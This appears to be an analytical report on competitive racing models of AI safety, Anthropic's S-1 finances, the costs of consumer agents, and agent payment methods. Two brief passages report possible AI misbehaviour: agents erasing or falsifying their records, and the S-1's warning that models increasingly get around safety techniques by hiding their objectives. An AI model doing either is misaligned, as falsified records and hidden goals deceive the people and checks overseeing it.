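The best-known model of how competition affects AI safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

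Suppose two companies have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either company is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. If one then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The company gains more than it loses, and the other company has the same incentive to cut. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.5, the gain from a further cut would equal the loss, so both companies stop there. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each company still wins half the time, but its average payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

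In general, teams without information choose s = µ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Companies | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding companies usually raises it, but can lower it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each company knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two companies to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak companies cut corners and a weak one is unlikely to beat four others.

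The risk of disaster is higher when companies know something about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a company that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public and e = 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Some of the model fits consumer agents. Several companies of similar ability are competing, and each can release sooner by testing less. Lock-in also acts like enmity, since a company loses more when a user settles with a rival for years. But Muse, Dots and Grok Bot are all on sale at once, so there is no single winner, and their makers can repair safeguards after release. A mistake such as a bad hotel booking doesn't destroy the industry. An unpopular agent can still do harm, whereas in the model only the winner's safety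 matters. The model also omits customers, who might prefer a safer product. Its percentages therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the risks of consumer agents, but its explanation of how rivals can all lose by cutting safeguards still applies.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Companies in that model choose once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when this risk is low and slow down when it is high, even without a government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible.

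Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research, and that outpacing that research brings a constant risk of disaster. Both firms would be better off slowing down if the risk exceeded 5% a year. But a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rival, so the race can continue even when the risk is above 5%.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide what they have built, since a firm can then gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts. For Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, more information increases the danger, because they model a single race in which news of a close rival only gives a firm a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use that information to check that their rival has slowed down.

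Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs race. Each lab wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In an illustrative case with three labs, racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk if racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and about 44% if it carries a 25% risk. These shares follow from assumptions rather than measurement, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. In the model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

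There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more, but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe move, and neither did their general attitude to risk. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more when behind, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. A company's board may also behave differently from a volunteer in a game.

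### Why the market might reward control

A provider of personal agents needs trust more than most software companies do. People won't connect a bank account to an agent they expect to misuse it, and without the account the agent can't do the work that justifies its price. Safeguards can therefore increase sales. Lock-in makes them more valuable, because a provider could lose five years of income if its agent empties the account of a user who would otherwise have stayed that long.

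Business customers are in a stronger position than individuals because they can test an agent on their own records, demand logs and write penalties into the contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells its AI to competing firms, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore leads agencies to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. With five agencies selling close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), each agency's reward for reducing accident costs is, by Tsoy's formulas, about 3.7 times as large as it would be under coordination.

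The provider also invests in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model, even though Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It invests more when customers pay the running cost plus a fixed fee than when they pay a marked-up price for each token, because the mark-up discourages use and leaves less profit to gain from improvements. Fines for accidents also raise investment.

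Liability can extend these incentives to protecting people who never bought the agent, by making the provider pay for harm to them. Insurance can make the incentive more regular, because an insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to inspect the agent's safeguards and charge less for better ones. Better safeguards then save the provider money every year, even before a disaster shows their value.

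Each part of this argument has limits. The provider in Tsoy's model may still invest too little, because it must share the gains with its customers, and fiercer competition can leave agencies with less profit to spend on safety. The model covers only small, frequent errors whose cost falls on the firms, and excludes catastrophes. It is hard to insure against mistakes that many copies of an agent share. Reputation depends on people knowing which agent did what, and Hadfield and Koh note that agents lack the legal identity and registration that firms have. They add that agents might erase or falsify their records.

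### Which incentive should win

A provider profits from dropping a safeguard if

G > qH

Suppose a provider gains G by dropping a safeguard, because it saves money and attracts customers sooner. Dropping the safeguard also raises, by q, the chance that harm occurs and people trace it back to the provider, which would then lose H in future sales and damages. If G is $10 million and H is $100 million, the safeguard is worth keeping when q is above 10%.

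Markets should do best with harms that users notice quickly, such as a charge for the wrong flight. The user sees it on the card statement and knows which agent to blame, so q is high. Business customers who keep good records raise q further.

Steering, by contrast, can do a lot of harm that hardly anyone notices. If an agent costs each of a million users $20 by choosing a slightly worse hotel, the total harm is $20 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Reputation also does little to protect people who aren't part of the sale, so they depend on liability.

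The balance also depends on the provider's position. A company that is falling behind has fewer future sales to lose than an established one (a smaller H) and more to gain from a successful release, which might save it (a larger G). Competition should therefore weaken safeguards most while users are choosing their first agent and among companies that are falling behind.

H has an upper limit for a disaster that would hurt every provider, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Outside audits can raise q by finding dangerous shortcuts, but they don't reduce G. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord's audits can lower the risk by improving safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

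## What providers earn from agents and what agents cost to run

How much a provider gains by moving faster depends on what its agents earn after costs. Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to estimate this from leaks, published prices and executives' remarks. On 26 October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must give US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on 2 November.

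### Anthropic's revenue and profit

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, partly because of price cuts and discounts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

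| 2026, in billions of dollars | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) points out that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one of the last seven. Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than the same capacity on a multi-year contract, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Anthropic prefers an adjusted margin that also excludes pay in shares, which fell from 19% to 15%. Pay in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted margin makes the business look somewhat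 more profitable than it is.

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into its shares. The value of those notes on its books rose with the company's valuation, but no cash left the company. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra.

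These interim accounts are unaudited. They are still better evidence than a press release, because investors can sue over false figures in an S-1.

### Running cost and the cost of staying ahead

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and earned $16.28 billion from them, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. That is about 15 cents of running cost for each dollar of revenue, or a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A year earlier the cost was about 88 cents. (Kahn says it has since risen by 135%, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, gives revenue of $1.16 billion for that half-year.)

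Better chips and software explain much of the fall. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Nvidia's newer GB300 system with its older H100. At its best, the new system produces about 17 times as many tokens per second from each chip but costs only about 70% more to own and run, so each token costs roughly a tenth as much. On one recent chip, better software alone raised output 14-fold. The measurements used an open model, so Anthropic's own savings may differ.

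Serving customers is the smaller part of the computing bill, though. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing for research and development at $9.7 billion in the same half-year. Of each dollar of revenue, just under 15 cents went on serving customers, just under 60 on computing for future models and about 30 on everything else, which adds up to a loss of about 4 cents. (Anthropic also says that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Kahn's two figures together give only $1.35, so the company must be counting differently.)

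Whether Anthropic's products are profitable therefore depends on whether their costs include research. An accountant can reasonably leave it out of the cost of a booking or a piece of code that an existing model produces. But a company that stopped developing new models would soon have to cut its prices, so most of that 60 cents is a cost of staying in business as long as the race lasts.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

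The reported breakdown of Anthropic's revenue groups customers by how they pay and doesn't separate agent use from chatbot use. Businesses that pay based on usage accounted for about 80% of first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion.

Coding agents clearly bring in a large part of Anthropic's revenue. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest driver of growth and says that it passed a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $2.5 billion in February. Galileo Research (2026), an unsigned investment memo, puts the whole company's run rate that month at $14 billion, which would make Claude Code's share about 18%. Agents probably bring in more than that, because many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models and pay by the token.

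Agents may also explain the growth in spending by existing customers. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that these customers as a group now spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. A firm that moves from chatbots to agents could easily increase its bill that much without hiring anyone, since one task can take dozens of model calls. In an extreme case, Nishball and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis has spent on Claude at an annual rate of up to $10.95 million, and that its spending on tokens equals about 30% of its staff pay. They consider this money well spent.

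### Computing that Anthropic has promised to buy

By 2 November, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Earlier estimates were lower because the first version of the filing left the total blank. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

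About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But Anthropic's total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

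The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, while its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. It then owes about $381 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. To cover that average, revenue would have to rise by more than 70% from the third-quarter pace, before Anthropic pays any staff. Anthropic has recently grown faster than that, and Sacra estimates its run rate at $80 billion by October. But Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

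Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so it can still pay its bills if demand is weak.

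Even so, commitments like these strengthen the incentive to release early. A company that must pay for computing whether or not anyone uses it loses more from each month of delay, which raises G, its gain from dropping a safeguard. Anthropic's cash makes early release less urgent than it would be for a financially weaker company with similar contracts.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its agents

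Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company warns that AI systems acting with less human oversight could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". It also says that customers and users could bring claims over what an agent did, and that the law on this is uncertain (Reuters, *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*, 2026). These agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time. Anthropic is also unsure how far its contracts would protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

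Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. That makes insurers less likely to push providers towards better safeguards, at least for the worst cases. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure whether its models are behaving as intended may decline, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

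Lawyers write risk factors to be complete, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic takes these harms seriously enough to disclose them, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the harms are.

### Muse, Dots and Grok Bot

Personal agents cover their costs less easily than Anthropic's business products do, because most of their users pay a fixed price or nothing.

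| Agent | Price | Reported use | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Free for most purposes, with a $100 plan for heavy users | More than 10 million accounts by 21 October | Meta plans to cover it with a cut of purchases |
| Dots (OpenAI) | From $100 a month at launch, $20 since 2 December | Open only to paying subscribers | "On the compute heavy side" |
| Grok Bot (SpaceXAI) | Paid, with usage limits | 800,000 paid weekly users | "Unsustainably high relative to revenue" |

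The user numbers for Muse and Grok Bot are not comparable. Zuckerberg's figure for Muse counts everyone in the US and Canada who set up an account in its first month and a half, including people who tried it once. A paid weekly user of Grok Bot is worth far more to its provider than a user counted that way.

Both remarks about cost come from *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026). Musk made his in early November and suggested that SpaceXAI was giving Grok Bot less computing power, so users would reach their limits sooner. His remark is more believable than a boast because executives rarely volunteer that a new product loses money, but it also gave him a reason for offering paying users less. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, made the remark about Dots. He expected costs to fall quickly as computing became more efficient, but features such as "background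 mode" use more computing power because they keep Dots running more of the time.

Meta has the most users to serve for free. If an average Muse account cost $5 a month to run, which is a guess, 10 million of them would cost $600 million a year. At a 5% commission, each account would have to buy $100 of goods a month through Muse to cover its cost.

At first, the large model GPT-6 Astra handled every task for a Dot. In November, OpenAI cut its costs by introducing an automatic router, which sends some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model that needs less computing. Suppose Terra costs a fifth as much per task as Astra and handles 70% of tasks. The average cost per task would then fall to 44% of what it was (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2). If Terra failed at a tenth of its tasks and Astra had to redo them, the average would be 51%.

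The router may send a task to the wrong model without anyone noticing. A good router would reserve Astra for tasks that are difficult or where a mistake would be expensive. Rescheduling a flight, for example, is easy, but a mistake can be expensive.

### What a $200 plan buys

The best public evidence that providers sell some agents very cheaply is a test SemiAnalysis ran in June 2026. SemiAnalysis measured how much work a $200 monthly plan allowed before its usage limit took effect, then priced that work at API prices, the published per-token rates. OpenAI's plan allowed up to $14,000 of use and Anthropic's up to $8,000.

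It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI loses $13,800 on such a customer. API price is what the provider charges, and it includes the provider's profit. Few people who use $14,000 worth of tokens on a $200 plan would have paid $14,000 for them, either, so it isn't lost revenue. What matters is the running cost. If that is 25% of API price, a customer who uses the entire limit costs OpenAI $3,500 and Anthropic $2,000. The plan breaks even when average use, as a share of the limit, is

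200 ÷ (API value of the full limit × running cost as a share of API price)

This gives 5.7% for OpenAI and 10% for Anthropic. Above that level of use, the plan loses money.

| Running cost as a share of API price | OpenAI's plan loses money above | Anthropic's plan loses money above |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.5% of the limit | 16.7% of the limit |
| 25% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 62% | 2.3% | 4% |

The 15% row uses the running cost in Anthropic's accounts. The 62% row uses the 38% margin that Nishball and colleagues estimate for Anthropic at the start of 2026. Both rows are approximate because Anthropic's accounts mix full-price sales with discounts and subscriptions, and applying Anthropic's costs to OpenAI is a guess.

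A few heavy users can determine whether subscriptions make or lose money. Suppose that 95 of every 100 subscribers use 3% of the limit and the other five use all of it, for an average of just under 8%. With running cost at 25%, OpenAI would lose about $7,500 a month on these 100 subscribers, and Anthropic would make about $4,300.

Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, more than five times as many as Meta. They estimate that agent work on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model costs about $0.99 per million tokens. This is far below the list price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, because an agent rereads the record of its earlier steps at each new step, and Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million for text it has already processed and stored. In SemiAnalysis's use, Claude Code read about 300 tokens for each one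 it wrote, and at least 90% of what it read was stored text. At exactly 90%, reading 300 million tokens and writing 1 million would cost $135 for the stored text, $150 for the new text and $25 for the writing, or $1.03 per million tokens overall.

At $0.99 per million tokens, an average SemiAnalysis employee would use almost $5,000 of tokens a month, about 62% of the limit on Anthropic's plan. If serving tokens costs 25% of their API price, that person would cost over $1,200 a month to serve and pay $200. An average Meta employee would use less than $1,000 of tokens and cost up to about $250, which is close to break-even. Both firms use AI heavily, so an ordinary subscriber probably uses less, but a plan that sells mainly to programmers could easily lose money.

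The June figures may be out of date, because providers can change limits and prices at short notice. SpaceXAI's cut to Grok Bot's computing shows how quickly a plan can become less generous. A price cut can also make a plan look less generous, even if its limit stays the same. In September, Anthropic reduced its charge for rereading stored text to $0.25 per million tokens on its newest models, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In the Opus example, a cut from $0.50 to $0.25 would lower the API value of the same work by about a fifth.

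### How far to trust leaks and outside estimates

Anthropic's accounts are broadly consistent with estimates that Nishball and colleagues made in May. They estimated a gross margin above 70% and a revenue run rate of about $44 billion. The margin for the half-year was about 85%, and second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year.

Leaks about recent results were also fairly accurate. Before the amendment, Bloomberg put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted margin at 11%, according to Mowshowitz. The revenue figure was nearly right, but Anthropic reported a margin of 15%. Margins depend more than revenue does on what a company decides to count.

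Leaked forecasts were less accurate. Galileo Research cites confidential projections, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which Anthropic expected to become profitable in 2028 or 2029. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, though not over the first nine months. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, treated $126.8 billion as capital that Anthropic had "deployed", but by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

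OpenAI had not filed comparable accounts by early November, so any conclusions about its finances should be cautious. Galileo Research reports that OpenAI's projected training costs for 2028 are $121 billion, about four times Anthropic's peak, and PitchBook estimated that OpenAI earned less than half as much revenue as Anthropic for each dollar of capital. Both figures suggest that OpenAI is burning a lot of cash, but neither measures how much. A projection of costs leaves out the revenue that will help pay for them, and PitchBook's ratio may count money that OpenAI has raised but not spent. Even an accurate figure for cash burn would reveal little about Dots, because OpenAI could lose billions on training new models while making money on every task its agents perform.

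### Whether providers sell agents at a loss

Providers may well be selling agents below cost to win the market. Muse is mostly free, the $200 plans lose money on their heaviest users, and Musk says that Grok Bot's costs are too high for its revenue. The theory of lock-in predicts that providers will sell below cost while people are choosing their first agent, then raise prices or tighten limits once users find it hard to leave.

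Nishball and colleagues take the opposite view, declaring that low margins are over for the leading providers. They argue that businesses will pay for the best model because its work is worth far more than its tokens cost, and that a shortage of computing power prevents any one company from serving everyone and undercutting its rivals. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors in this industry and is an enthusiastic customer of Anthropic, but the S-1 largely supports its estimate of running costs.

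These views mostly describe different customers. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, and it is very unlikely to be losing money on them, because its overall margin could not be 85% if it were. Losses are likely on consumers with flat-rate or free plans, but profits from business customers can cover those losses. A company with both kinds of customer can afford to give its agent away for longer than a startup such as Instinct.

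The optimistic view is less convincing on whether margins will last. Nishball and colleagues expected prices for the best models to hold, but Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it $600 million in a single quarter, and AllMind reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. But customers can pay more for the same work even when the list price per token is unchanged, because Claude models from version 4.7 on split the same text into about 30% more tokens.

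OpenAI's decision to offer Dots for $20 a month fits either view. The router may have made them cheap enough to sell at that price, or OpenAI may be accepting losses to catch up with Muse. If running cost is 25% of API price, $20 a month covers $80 worth of tokens at API prices. Those tokens have to cover the user's other ChatGPT use as well as the Dot's work, including every extra check it makes on that work.

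## Purchase records of agents that pay, and shops that refuse them

Meta and Instinct plan to rely on merchant commissions for income, so their agents have to be able to pay and shops have to let them in. Payment companies have made a lot of progress on enabling agents to pay. Getting shops to accept them is harder, because an agent that saves its user an evening of searching may also deprive the shop of advertising income and knowledge of its customers.

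### Four ways for an agent to pay

The simplest way for an agent to pay is to type the user's stored card number into the shop's checkout form, as a person would. This works at almost any online shop. But an agent given the number to buy a $60 bag can also use it to buy a $600 phone, and a dishonest shop that receives the number can charge the card again. Only the credit limit, the bank's fraud checks and the agent's own safeguards restrict the losses.

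An agent card credential is a substitute card number that works only within set limits, such as one shop, one amount or one date. The issuer keeps the real number and refuses any charge outside the limits, while the shop handles the substitute like any other card number. Link, a wallet run by the payment company Stripe, issues these numbers to Muse, and Stripe says it also helps power payments for Grok Bot and Instinct. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, uses the same idea. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Heretic Research dates to October 2025, deals with identity instead. An agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it from an unwanted bot.

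A signed mandate adds proof of what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, defines three kinds. An intent mandate records the user's instruction, such as "a cabin bag under $70". A cart mandate records the exact basket and price, and a payment mandate links that basket to the payment. Each is cryptographically signed, so later changes can be detected. Mandates don't move money themselves, and the payment can be made by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. They are most useful in a dispute. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that markets need a way to establish who authorised an agent's payment, what mandate limited it and whether the seller delivered. A mandate covers the first two, but it doesn't cover preferences the user never mentioned.

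The last method uses a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar. The main system is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains the steps. An agent asks a website for data, and the site replies with error code 402 ("Payment Required"), a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, the payment goes through on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and the site sends the data. Nobody has to open an account or approve anything. x402 suits tiny payments because a transfer on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, costs less than one cent. The card fee on a three-cent purchase could be more than the purchase itself.

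| Method | What the seller receives | What limits the agent | Where the schemes fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card number | The real card number | The credit limit and the agent's own safeguards | Any checkout form |
| Agent card credential | A substitute number | A shop, amount or date | Link, Mastercard's Agent Pay |
| Signed mandate | Proof of consent, alongside a payment | The terms the user signed | Google's AP2 |
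| Stablecoin payment | Digital dollars | The money in the wallet and any budget set on it | x402 |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, mainly carries the basket, delivery details and order updates between an AI assistant and a shop, though it also passes along a payment credential. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) says its purpose is to let users complete a purchase within a conversation. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, introduced in January 2026, does similar work.

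These schemes overlap, and the companies behind them are hedging by supporting more than one. Google has built x402 into AP2. Stripe is also a co-author of the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments within it. According to the data company Dune, Visa contributed a version of that protocol for cards. Card companies have a reason to take part. Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) reports that shares in Visa, Mastercard and American Express fell by as much as 5% in one session after a research firm described a scenario in which agents avoided card fees altogether.

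### One $60 purchase, from instruction to refund

Suppose the user going to Lisbon asks Muse for a cabin bag under $70 that fits the airline's limits. Muse finds one for $60 at a small shop that doesn't accept Link.

1. **Search.** Muse looks through shops in its own browser. The shop sees a visitor but may not know that it is an agent, and can block it if it looks suspicious.
2. **Approval.** Muse fills the basket and shows the user the total in the chat. The user can refuse, and Meta's separate Sentinel agent can also stop the request from leaving Muse's computer.
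3. **Credential.** Link issues a single-use card number that covers only the approved purchase. Link knows the user's real card. Muse does not see it, and neither does the shop.
4. **Payment.** Muse enters the number at checkout. The shop sees the number, the name and the delivery address, and can cancel the order. Link can reject a charge that doesn't match the approval, and the user's bank can decline the $60.
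5. **Refund.** The bag turns out to be too big. The user or Muse requests a return, and the shop sends $60 back to the single-use number, from which Link passes it on to the user. If the shop refuses, the user can dispute the charge.

The user's one good chance to stop a mistake here is the approval in step 2. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026) reports that Meta limits approvals to actions that are hard to undo, so that users keep reading them. But this approval lets the user quickly check whether the bag costs $60, and the mistake was about its size.

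At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can pay with the method the user has saved in Link instead of a single-use number. Meta says that Link's purchase protection also covers Muse, including no-fee returns on eligible purchases. PPC Land found that Link's published limits were in pounds, on a page for a service not available in every region, so it is unclear how much an American buyer could claim.

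Other payment methods would change who could intervene. With a stored card number, nothing in step 3 would prevent a second charge. With a mandate, the user could prove they had asked for a bag within the airline's limits, which would help show that the agent, not the shop, was at fault. A stablecoin payment would be final, so the user would get the $60 back only if the seller chose to send a new payment.

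### What people have bought

The best-known attempt to sell goods inside a chatbot was OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which launched in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, the same day OpenAI published ACP with Stripe. Users could buy products without leaving the conversation, at first from American sellers on Etsy, and the seller paid OpenAI a fee. OpenAI closed Instant Checkout within a year. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) concludes from the closure that signing up merchants doesn't mean shoppers will buy inside an agent, though OpenAI didn't give that explanation itself.

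It is plausible, though, because a checkout button saves little work. If filling in an address and card number takes three minutes, a user who values an hour at $40 saves $2, and a shopper whose details are already saved at the shop saves almost nothing. An agent that also compares forty bags and checks their sizes saves far more. So the failure of Instant Checkout is weaker evidence against Muse than it looks, but Meta and Instinct are still counting on a source of income that OpenAI tried and abandoned.

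Muse seems to have made a mix of everyday purchases so far. Users can link their accounts at Ticketmaster and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, and Oman Observer reports that Muse can then suggest a concert or a table and book it with one click. For general shopping, it can pay by filling in a form in its browser, connecting directly to shops that run on Shopify's software, or using Link, according to a technical analysis by the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas that PPC Land describes.

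Only the direct connections are likely to earn Meta much commission. A 5% commission on the bag would be $3, but a shop that has no agreement with Meta has no reason to pay it, unless it already rewards websites for sending customers. This gives Meta a reason to steer users towards shops that have signed up. There is little evidence yet of what shops will accept, and PYMNTS says few have tested merchant commissions. Direct connections are also still rare. In May 2026, a scan of more than three million websites found 26 with the files that Google's shopping protocol uses, PPC Land reports.

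Agents have sold far more in China. Alipay, the payment company, has reported more than 120 million transactions in one week through its AI payment service, which people use to order food and drinks inside Alibaba's Qwen assistant. Alibaba runs both the assistant and the delivery marketplace, and Alipay is an affiliate, so these orders don't depend on a marketplace letting in a rival's agent. The figure is Alipay's own, and ordering a bubble tea by chat is much closer to Instant Checkout than to handing an agent a whole task.

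### How much agents spend through x402

Anyone can count x402 payments because they appear on public blockchains. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base. Including other blockchains, FintecDaily puts the total at over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million. That is a small amount next to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which came to $50 million about every six and a half hours.

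Other totals differ because each source includes different blockchains and excludes different payments. Hodge, writing for the analysis company TRM Labs, covers three blockchains. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports on an academic study of only one blockchain, Base. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a total after filtering out some payments, while Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every payment that has the technical form of an x402 payment.

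| Count | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FintecDaily, all chains to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million | About 30 cents |
| Hodge, three chains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| EconoTimes, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Bitquery, five chains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion | $142 |

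A few large payments make up most of the value, so the average is misleading. FintecDaily reports that 87% of payments are between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, but payments above $1 accounted for 95% of the value on Base by June, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026). If that share also held for the $44.1 million in the study of Base, the smaller payments would total about $2.2 million, an average of less than two cents each.

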